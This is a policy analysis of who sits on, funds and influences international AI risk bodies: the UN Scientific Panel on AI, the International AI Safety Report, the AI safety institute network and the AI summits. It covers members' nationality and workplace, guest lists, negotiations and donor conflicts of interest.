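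The UN Panel is still much more geographically diverse than the Report's writing team. If its members are coded by their employer's headquarters, as the Report's writers were, two of them count under the United States: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, and Tuka Alhanai of New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. At least 12 of the 40 members, or 30%, are then outside Europe and North America, compared with one of the Report's 33 writers.

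The next IPCC assessment is a more demanding comparison. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that 42% of the more than 660 scientists writing it work at institutions in the Global South. On the UN Panel, 16 members (40%) are nationals of countries clearly in the Global South, but only six certainly work in one. Even if all the nationals of these countries whose workplaces are unclear work at home, the total is 11, or 28%. Definitions of the Global South vary, so a difference of a few percentage points would mean little, but this gap is larger.

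Counting by nationality or by workplace also changes how the co-chairs are classified. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Ressa of the Philippines meet that requirement by nationality, but Kherroubi Garcia's totals suggest that both work in North America.

### Do emigrants represent their home countries?

Kherroubi Garcia thinks the gap between the two counts is a symptom of Africa's brain drain, but doesn't regard it as bad for the Panel. Members who moved abroad "do not automatically shed" what makes them Senegalese, Iranian or Nigerian, and they have experience of more than one society. A scholar who left Dakar for Princeton may also find it easier to criticise American companies or the Senegalese government than a colleague who depends on either for a grant.

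However, researchers usually choose problems that their colleagues, students and funders find interesting. Someone who has worked in Zurich or Pittsburgh for ten years has probably absorbed much of the local view of which problems are serious, and may know less about, for example, how a ministry in Cairo is using AI this year. If so, replacing an American with an Iranian colleague from the same department might not change the Panel's list of risks much.

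Envoy makes a related argument about institutions, that inclusion on the Panel works "through individual mobility rather than systemic capacity", so a country can appear on the list while its universities do not. The piece wrongly gives the number of countries as 40. Its claim that over two thirds of members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there can't be checked against the biographies, which give one country per person. But the argument doesn't depend on either figure. Even if Dieng raised all of Senegal's concerns, a seat for a Princeton professor would do little to build AI research in Dakar.

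The biographies are only a few lines on a website, so they are weak evidence of how much emigrants keep the concerns of their home countries. The biography of Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, mentions "advancing AI for Africans by Africans". Dieng's describes research on AI and the natural sciences, and El-Assady's a lab for interactive visualisation. From these alone, Marivate, who stayed, seems more concerned with Africa than the two who left.

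In an interview with the UN's news service, published by Global Issues as *Putting humans at the centre* (2026), El-Assady called for public digital infrastructure to give everyone who wants to develop AI the resources to do so. She also wanted AI models to include more cultures and languages, "so that they are not limited to a small number of countries". This is some evidence that an emigrant can raise concerns common in poorer countries. She also discussed watermarks for AI-generated content and when to rely on human judgement, which commonly interest human-computer interaction specialists in any country.

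Danish (2026) wrote *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* in a personal capacity while working for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Danish asks the Panel to estimate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, find out who bears the costs of unequal adoption, assess ways of sharing the benefits of AI, and map the many forums that discuss AI governance and check whether they reflect the South's priorities. China's representative likewise told the Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the Panel.

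El-Assady's call for public infrastructure is close to Danish's request for better access to AI. Payment for data does not come up in the interview. Much of what Danish wants concerns who gains from AI, which even an accurate list of hazards could easily leave out. The Panel's mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so its members are free to take up these requests. Knowing who argued for them, and whether they worked in Kampala or in Pittsburgh, would be much better evidence about representation than counting members by nationality or workplace.

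### Companies and disciplines

Sorting members by their main post gives the following result. Where a biography mentions several posts, the table generally uses the first.

| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities | 26 |
| US technology companies | 4 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Public research bodies and programmes | 3 |
| Non-profits and news media | 2 |
| Not stated | 2 |

The four members at American technology companies are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Tadesse of Microsoft, Nickel of Meta and Savarese of Salesforce. Employees of large AI developers are full authors on the panel, unlike on the Report. These four hold only 10% of the seats, but under a consensus rule four people can slow a text down.

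None of the four is listed as American. They come from France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy, and at least two work outside the United States, Barral in Paris and Tadesse in Kenya. Counts by nationality and by workplace therefore each miss part of America's presence on the Panel. Tadesse, for example, is African by both measures but has an American employer. If employees of American companies count as American wherever they live, the US total rises from seven to ten.

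The other three company members are Neznamov, Dramé and Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Alhanai, Marivate and Piotr Sankowski also helped to found companies while holding academic jobs, so at least ten members have some stake in the industry. Members' conflict-of-interest disclosures are a better guide to these ties than the sector label, which can miss them.

The Panel is less diverse by discipline than by any measure of geography. Kherroubi Garcia counts two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. The remaining 32 would be mostly computer scientists and engineers. The categories are rough (Leslie Teo, who leads the development of a Southeast Asian language model, used to be chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund), but the imbalance is clear. It could easily affect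 the list of risks more than nationality does, because computer scientists from Uganda and Finland have read many of the same papers, while a labour economist from either country would have read different ones.

### How much say governments should have

The idea for the Panel came from an earlier UN group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024. It had 39 members, one fewer than the Panel, and similar aims for regional and gender balance. Guterres convened it without a vote in the Assembly. Because its job was to give policy advice, it was closer to government and business than the Panel is. One co-chair, Carme Artigas, was a Spanish government official when it started, and the other, James Manyika, was a Google executive. The Panel has a three-year term and a mandate to assess research, so governments had more reason to argue about who would control it.

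A first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, split the work between an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the Assembly to serve in a personal capacity, and 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a sharper separation in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. The Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states, and a separate expert committee would have 15 to 20 scientists with no direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups, each with up to three industry-linked experts, would do much of the research.

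The council would approve the slate of experts and the annual report. Any state on it could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. Morse and colleagues argued that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved, and that a two-thirds rule is faster than the consensus the IPCC needs. Under their rule, no single government could have blocked a finding, but 27 together could have overruled the scientists, and 14 could have blocked the report's approval.

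The proposal would also have settled some of the risk categories in advance. One working group, on risks, would have covered malicious use, loss of control and malfunctions, and another, on AI's impacts, would have covered labour markets, climate and privacy. The proposal suggested the UK's AI safety institute as vice-chair of the risk group, which would have tied the UN's work closely to the Report's.

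In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and some role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he was not a neutral observer, but he gives reasons for both positions: governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities, and scientists need freedom to publish findings that governments dislike.

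The result was closer to what the richer countries wanted. The Panel is a single body of 40 experts, with no council of states, and governments can nominate candidates but can't insist on them. The Council on Foreign Relations describes wide agreement on keeping the Panel independent of big technology companies, but doubts this is possible while four members work for them. The Oxford criteria would have barred all seven members who work for companies from the expert committee, along with Qinghua Lu, who works for Australia's national science agency.

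The argument over nominations is connected to the gap between nationality and workplace, because ministries are more likely to know scientists who work in their own country than those who have moved abroad. Governments nominate many of the IPCC's authors, which may be one reason why more of them work in the Global South. But government nominees can be close to their governments, a complaint Ukraine made about Neznamov. Giving more seats to people who work at home might therefore make the panel somewhat less independent, at least when those members come from countries where the state controls the research jobs.

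The resolution left the Panel's working rules open because governments could not agree on them. At the February vote, the UK's representative asked the Panel's members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

Governments disagreed again over the UN's role in November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance that also dealt with support for the Panel. The committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. Mexico voted in favour but called for respect for the Panel's existing mandate. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue, where the Panel will present its findings.

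## Country lists: AI safety institutes and summit invitations

Governments also help define AI risks by joining networks and signing declarations. The best-known count of their participation is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the UN Panel. Seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, and 118 had joined none.

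### How the sample produces the figure of 118

The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024)

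Only the seven G7 members could have joined all seven initiatives, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. Without that statement, nine countries would have joined every initiative, since the two that had joined six must have been missing only that one. The choice of initiatives therefore largely determined the first half of the finding.

The second half is more informative, because the absent countries are so unevenly spread.

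| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 48 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 |
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 118 | 193 |

But the total depends heavily on what the sample leaves out. The advisory body excluded UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, a briefing for a project on civil society participation, Sengupta (2026) notes that 193 states adopted that recommendation. Including it would have brought the figure of 118 close to zero. The sample of seven is also small. Sengupta cites a count of more than 50 international AI governance initiatives by October 2023, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system.

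The advisory body disclosed in a footnote that it had excluded UN texts. The exclusion is defensible because almost every country can join a UN text, so a sample without them shows which countries are included when a smaller group decides. However, the advisory body was also arguing for a larger UN role in AI, and the exclusion made that argument look stronger.

The UN count also left out regional agreements. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an African declaration on AI in April 2025. The declaration came after the UN count, but it shows that the figure of 48 absent African countries is a poor measure of their interest in AI governance, since many of them were working on it elsewhere.

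The count also mixes different kinds of participation. For the Council of Europe convention, it includes countries that helped with the drafting, while for most of the others it includes countries that endorsed a finished text. Counting signatures to the convention instead would have left out Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, which, according to Okolo and Raji, all took part in the negotiations but had not signed by July 2025.

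### The ten members of the institute network

The institute network is much smaller. The AI Security Institute lists the network's ten members in 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one clearly in the Global South. No member is from Latin America. Together the ten have roughly 14% of the world's population.

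This list began with one session at the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies on the second day to discuss testing the next generation of models. No African or Latin American government took part, nor did China or India. Six months later in Seoul, the same eleven governments agreed to create the network. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found only two differences between the Seoul signatories and the network's first members. Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

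The American government called these ten the "initial" members in 2024, but the list has not changed in the two years since.

Having an institute is neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. The table combines Sengupta's overview of the main institutes with the network's list.

| Country or bloc | National body since | Stated focus | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and ways to reduce the risks | Yes |
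| United States | November 2023 | Measurement, standards and evaluations | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | Evaluation methods and standards | Yes |
| European Union | May 2024 | Enforcing the EU's AI Act, evaluation, AI adoption | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Multilingual testing, AI in public services | Yes |
| Canada | November 2024 | Synthetic content, disinformation, cybersecurity | Yes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Technical limitations, misuse, loss of control | Yes |
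| France | January 2025 | Security and scientific assessment of AI | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | Safety research using Indian data and languages | No |
| Australia | November 2025 | Monitoring new technologies, risks and harms | Yes |
| Kenya | Not in the overview | Not in the overview | Yes |

France and Australia joined the network before they had institutes, while India has had one since January 2025 and is still not a member. India's institute was set up two months after the network's first meeting. That may explain why India was not a founding member, but it doesn't explain why India hasn't joined since. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, so it is unclear whether India applied, declined or was never asked.

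China's national counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, launched in February 2025. It is an awkward match for the other institutes because it is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single government agency. The larger obstacle to including China is probably political. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested including Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers instead.

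American statements since then suggest that the reluctance remains. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US participation aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A network with that aim would have trouble admitting China, however good Chinese institutions' tests were.

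If the network's work affects which risks governments test for, the absence of India and China, the world's two most populous countries, matters more than the exact number of members. Sengupta says India's institute is designed around the country's social and linguistic diversity, a different starting point from testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

### Equal membership, unequal capacity

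To test a frontier model before its release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Members of the network differ greatly in all three.

The institutes' founding budgets differed widely. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The British sum is more than three times the Canadian one and more than ten times the American one, though the comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and exclude some resources, such as access to government supercomputers.

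Staff numbers are even harder to compare. By 2025, the UK institute had over 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees, but many were lawyers and policy specialists, and the office also has to enforce the AI Act.

The British and American institutes recruited some senior staff from AI companies. The UK hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, head of AI safety. People with this background have rare knowledge of how developers build and test models, but they may also share the companies' view of which risks are most serious. Adan and colleagues mention that critics already consider the institutes too close to AI companies, although Adan and colleagues' own worry about adding companies to the network is partly about how it would look.

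The institutes differ most in their access to models. Companies mostly grant access voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues expected that only some of the institutes might get it. Sharing test results would help the others, but it could also make companies less willing to cooperate, and governments are reluctant to share findings about cyberattacks or weapons with countries outside their intelligence alliances. A member without its own access could therefore attend every meeting and still have to rely on the company's published report to learn about a model's most dangerous capabilities.

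Adan and colleagues proposed making these differences official. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, and those with newer efforts would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. The UK and the United States would probably have held the permanent seats on a secretariat. This structure would have reflected more accurately which countries can do the work, but Kenya, the network's only African member, would most likely have been an associate without a vote.

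In December 2025 the UK became the network's coordinator, which its government says will let it help shape how other countries measure AI. The US also seems to have influenced the network's guidance. NIST says the network's early consensus on automated testing reflects many of the efforts of NIST's own institute, including a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute confirms that the network's first guidance document builds on that guide. Members from Singapore, Canada and France have each written a follow-up paper on an open question, such as how much evaluators should disclose.

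Sengupta calls Kenya's inclusion "significant symbolic progress" but reports concerns that shared benchmarks may not reflect linguistic, cultural and economic diversity. Kenya could have raised such concerns in meetings without any public record of it. The public record does show that the guidance started from an American document, which is not apparent from a list of ten equal members.

### Who was invited to Bletchley

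The summits had much longer guest lists. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 governments and organisations that had confirmed they would attend. Seven are multilateral organisations, such as UNESCO and the OECD. The table sorts the other 113 by headquarters and leaves out the UK government because it was the host.

| Headquarters | Governments | Companies and related bodies | Academia and civil society |
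|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | Host | 9 | 13 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rest of Europe | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of Asia | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oceania | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 46 |

Seventeen of the 27 governments were from outside Europe and North America, but only 12 of the 86 other organisations were. About three quarters of the 86 were American or British. The Report's contributors show a similar pattern, with geographically diverse governments and experts mostly from two countries. Africa had three governments and only two other organisations: Rise Networks, a Nigerian company, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

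UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 American organisations in the industry group, one fewer than the table shows. The difference may come from a borderline case such as EleutherAI, which began as an online research collective. UKTN also found that six of the 40 were not technology companies, including the trade body techUK.

The academic group is similarly mixed. Only 17 of its 46 entries are universities or university centres, and three of those belong to Oxford. The rest include think tanks, national academies, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work.

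The list names organisations but not people, so it doesn't show how many delegates each one sent. In January 2024, a member of Parliament asked for the names, and the minister replied that a more detailed list would follow "in due course" (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

### Complaints about exclusion and the host's reply

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister. According to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, they wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". In the version quoted by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, they also criticised the agenda as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules.

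The TUC had coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. None of the three was on the official list, and neither was any other trade union, which supports the complaint about workers. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the organisers made the broader claim that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices". This is only partly right, because the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both prominent critics of the industry, were on the list.

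AI Now's director, Amba Kak, attended both days and spoke to government leaders and company executives on the second. Her main concern in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023) was that a few companies are gaining control over the economy and social institutions. At least one critic was therefore able to raise a topic outside the host's chosen theme.

The British organisers defended the short guest list mainly on practical grounds. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said that Bletchley Park was small and the meeting needed a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About a hundred people were to attend, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The size of the venue explains why the list was short, but not why it had 21 American companies and related bodies and no unions.

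Afterwards the UK government told Parliament that it had brought together an "unprecedented range of attendees", and that the 28 governments behind the declaration represented most of the world's population. The population claim is correct, but China and India account for much of the total. Saying that the governments represented these people also assumes that a government speaks for everyone in its country, which the unions and campaign groups disputed.

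The AI Fringe (2023), a series of events held outside the summit that week in London and elsewhere, aimed to include historically underrepresented communities and cover topics beyond frontier AI. It gave more people a platform, but governments wrote their declaration separately.

### How the summits grew

The number of countries involved rose sharply after the first two summits.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Countries endorsing the main text |
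|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | 28 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 or more | 27 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 | 58 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | 86, then 89 |

The Seoul figures are for the ministerial statement, and the EU endorsed all four texts but is not counted as a country. The second column counts governments for Bletchley but the countries of all participants for Paris. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which reproduces the Paris statement, mentions "participants from over 100 countries", including companies, researchers and civil society, so a country could be in the Paris total because a single researcher took part.

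The New Delhi summit was the first of the four to take place in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The article's headline gives 81 endorsements, but its text quotes an official total of 88. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) breaks this total down into 86 countries and two international organisations.

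The UN's count is out of date. It showed 75 countries that had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the UN's sample and 118 that had joined none. If 89 UN members have endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at least 14 of them must be among those 118, so adding the declaration to the sample would reduce the number of absent countries to 104 or fewer.

Whether those countries gained much is less clear. The New Delhi declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), which makes it easier to sign. The United States and the UK endorsed it, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), after refusing to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, quotes the British side as saying it would sign only what was in the national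 interest. The Paris signatories did include China, India and the African Union Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), so a missing signature can reflect either a powerful government's decision not to sign or a weak government's exclusion.

### Attending, signing and drafting

The guest list for the Bletchley summit differs slightly from the list of signatories in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024, while Chile signed it but was not on the guest list.

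The British government announced the declaration on the opening day (UK government, 2023), so officials must have agreed the text before most of the guests had spoken. Kak's remarks on the second day came too late to affect it, as did anything the 40 companies said at the summit. Companies and civil society groups may have reached officials earlier, and the government published a summary of its engagement before the summit.

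The declaration calls human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", but its agenda for future work is about frontier AI, with particular concern for cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Governments therefore promised to work on a much narrower set of topics than the declaration mentions.

Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean more than being invited to the sidelines or signing agreements "after they have been drafted". By that standard, a long list of endorsements is weak evidence of inclusion. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration after the summit had ended. Their signatures don't show whether they commented on drafts.

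A record of who ran the negotiations would be better evidence than a list of who attended. For the New Delhi summit, Sengupta reports that Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI with India. The group's stated concerns were algorithmic bias, misinformation, errors in autonomous decisions and unexpected model behaviour. Two of the three chairs came from the Global South, which is more meaningful than the presence of 118 countries. But chairs don't write everything, and civil society groups complain that AI policy processes in general are opaque and lack clear rules for their participation.

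### The Paris Call of November 2026

Some meetings are still small. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Two of the civil society organisations have close ties to the Report, since Bengio leads LawZero and SaferAI employs one of the Report's writers.

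A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also listed nine companies, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI, and had no civil society section. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory, and no Latin American country is on either list. The Canadian text calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

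Some of the most important absentees had been invited. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked enforcement power, a different objection from the one the unions had made at Bletchley.

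The Paris Call emphasises the risks of dangerous misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and of models that act autonomously or escape human control. It doesn't mention bias, privacy or job losses. The signatories were a small and mostly rich group, but Macron's office had chosen frontier models as the topic as well as choosing the guests, so a different group invited to discuss the same topic might well have produced much the same list of risks.

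## Funding records and declarations of interest

Lists of members and guests don't show who pays for the work. Money can reach the people who assess AI risks through the body's own budget, its secretariat or a member's employer, or go to a member personally as pay or shares. The public record is best for the body's budget and almost empty for members' personal pay and shares.

| Who receives the money | UN Panel | The Report, 2026 edition |
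|---|---|---|
| The body | Four named donors, no amounts | UK government, no amount |
| The secretariat | Named staff from UN agencies, no budget | Named staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, no budget |
| Members' employers | Most employers, but not their funders | Nearly all employers, but not their funders |
| Members themselves | Disclosure to the UN, no published declarations | No published declarations |

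### The UN Panel's donors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions". The fund is the American foundation of Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay.

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, object that the acknowledgement gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from in-kind help. A government that lent a venue for the Panel's three-day meeting would look the same on this list as one that paid for most of the year's work. They also find it awkward that a panel warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. But they state that none of this is evidence of capture, where a panel comes to serve the interests it is supposed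 to assess.

Omidyar Network (2026) reports about $23.5 million in grants for 2025 and net assets of about $411 million at the end of that year, so its gift to the Panel is presumably at most a few million dollars. Because American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, the exact figure may come out in 2027, if the gift was money rather than services.

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can match one government's money to one piece of work. Pooling would help less if there were still only four donors, because any of them could leave a large funding gap by withdrawing.

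The secretariat is a separate problem because the office that coordinates it, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, has to raise money and so has a reason to keep donors happy. Two of the office's staff handle the Panel's fundraising and logistics. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had not wanted to give the office this job, partly because UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes skew their advice to serve their own interests. Tucker and colleagues ask for a firewall between the office and the Panel's scientific work. That separation already exists in part, since the drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance.

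Members' employers also support the Panel, though they are not on the donor list. Members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's automatic summary of a UN briefing. They held over 60 online meetings in the three months before the preliminary report, nearly five a week, though probably nobody had to attend all of them. A large company or a rich university can release someone for this work more easily than a small African research centre can.

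### The Byline Times investigation

Guterres described the Panel as "fully independent" when the preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Less than three months later, the British outlet Byline Times challenged that description. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the outlet, the UN responded by acknowledging conflicts of interest.

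A conflict of interest exists when someone has a stake that could affect their judgement, whether or not it does. The UN can therefore acknowledge conflicts without conceding that they changed any finding. The founding resolution already assumed that some members would have interests to disclose.

Other records confirm at least four ties between the Panel and investors in the two companies.

| Tie to the Panel | Tie to OpenAI or Anthropic |
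|---|---|
| The Omidyar Network Fund is a donor | Omidyar Network spent $1.5 million on Anthropic shares in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind employs Joëlle Barral | Google had invested at least $2.5 billion in Anthropic by 2024 |
| Microsoft employs Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI |
| Jaan Tallinn funds LawZero, which Bengio leads | Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021 |

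Omidyar Network itself announced its purchase of Anthropic shares. It hoped that investors who shared the company's mission would help protect its safety priorities, even with a small stake. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar Network and two other foundations paid $7.5 million for just under 250,000 shares, which had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network's part would have bought about 50,000 shares. Anthropic's value has since risen so much that any shares it has kept are worth far more than they cost. The shares may belong to Omidyar Network's investment company rather than to the foundation that supports the Panel.

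Google's investment in Anthropic was more than 1,600 times as large as Omidyar Network's, and a Google employee is an author of the Panel's text. Concerns about Anthropic's shareholders therefore apply much more to Google than to Omidyar Network. The four members at American technology companies may also own shares in their employers, which often pay staff partly in stock, but no public declaration shows whether they do.

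Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has a less direct tie. He gave money to a non-profit whose leader co-chairs the Panel. Each extra link makes a tie weaker evidence of influence, and with enough links almost every prominent AI researcher has a tie to OpenAI or Anthropic. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists Tallinn and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, among the 39 members of the body that proposed the Panel. Governments later settled the Panel's design in their own negotiations.

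The Panel's critics also have institutional and financial ties. Tucker and colleagues published their essay, one of the most detailed criticisms of the Panel, in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The magazine has received grants from Omidyar Network, which is also a donor to the Panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the essay's writers, served on the High-Level Advisory Body, and the EU and Sweden's Wallenberg Foundation fund the writers' lab. The writers and the editor disclosed these ties below the essay, but the Panel's members have published no similar disclosures.

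### LawZero's funders

LawZero is relevant to both bodies because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. At its launch in June 2025, LawZero (2025) named five donors: Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation was also a backer by January 2026. LawZero now also advertises support from NVIDIA, whose chips most AI developers use.

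The largest commitment came from the governments of Canada and Germany, which promised LawZero up to C$300 million in September 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Germany therefore supports both the Panel and its co-chair's non-profit. The money is unlikely to be a reward for the Panel's findings, because the two countries had named LawZero as a possible area for cooperation in February, five months before the preliminary report. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents this cooperation as part of an industrial policy to build up domestic AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

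At its launch, LawZero said that being a non-profit would insulate it from "market and government pressures". On its website, it now mentions only market pressures and thanks its "government partners". The new wording is more accurate, because an organisation that may receive C$300 million from governments cannot credibly claim to be insulated from them.

LawZero also has an interest that doesn't depend on who funds it. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, systems that make predictions but don't pursue goals, as a safer alternative to the AI agents that companies are building. Its work becomes more valuable if people think ordinary agents are dangerous. The UN Panel's preliminary report warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and LawZero advertises "strong safety guarantees" for its own approach. The wording is similar, but the warning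 is correct, and a broad majority of the Panel's 40 members accepted the text.

Bengio adopted this research direction in 2023, by LawZero's account, and became chair of the Report the same year, well before the non-profit existed. Donations to LawZero therefore can't explain the views he held when the UK chose him. However, Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research at his institute in 2017, so the dates don't rule out that funder's influence on those views. LawZero's money could in principle have affected the 2026 edition of the Report, whose planning began in February 2025, but there is no evidence that it did.

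### Who pays for the Report

An article in Tech Policy Press calls the Report "UK-funded", and several details in the 2026 edition support this. The Crown owns the copyright, and enquiries go to an address at the British government's technology department. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila. Bengio and colleagues describe the Report's process and independence in the opening pages, but they don't give a budget there or say whether the writers were paid or how the UK and Mila divided the costs.

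The Report therefore has less financial disclosure than the UN Panel, which at least has a page for its donors. The Report has only one main funder, though, and readers know a good deal about its priorities. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has a stronger case for its budget if the Report takes dangerous capabilities seriously. British officials probably care about the Report's scope.

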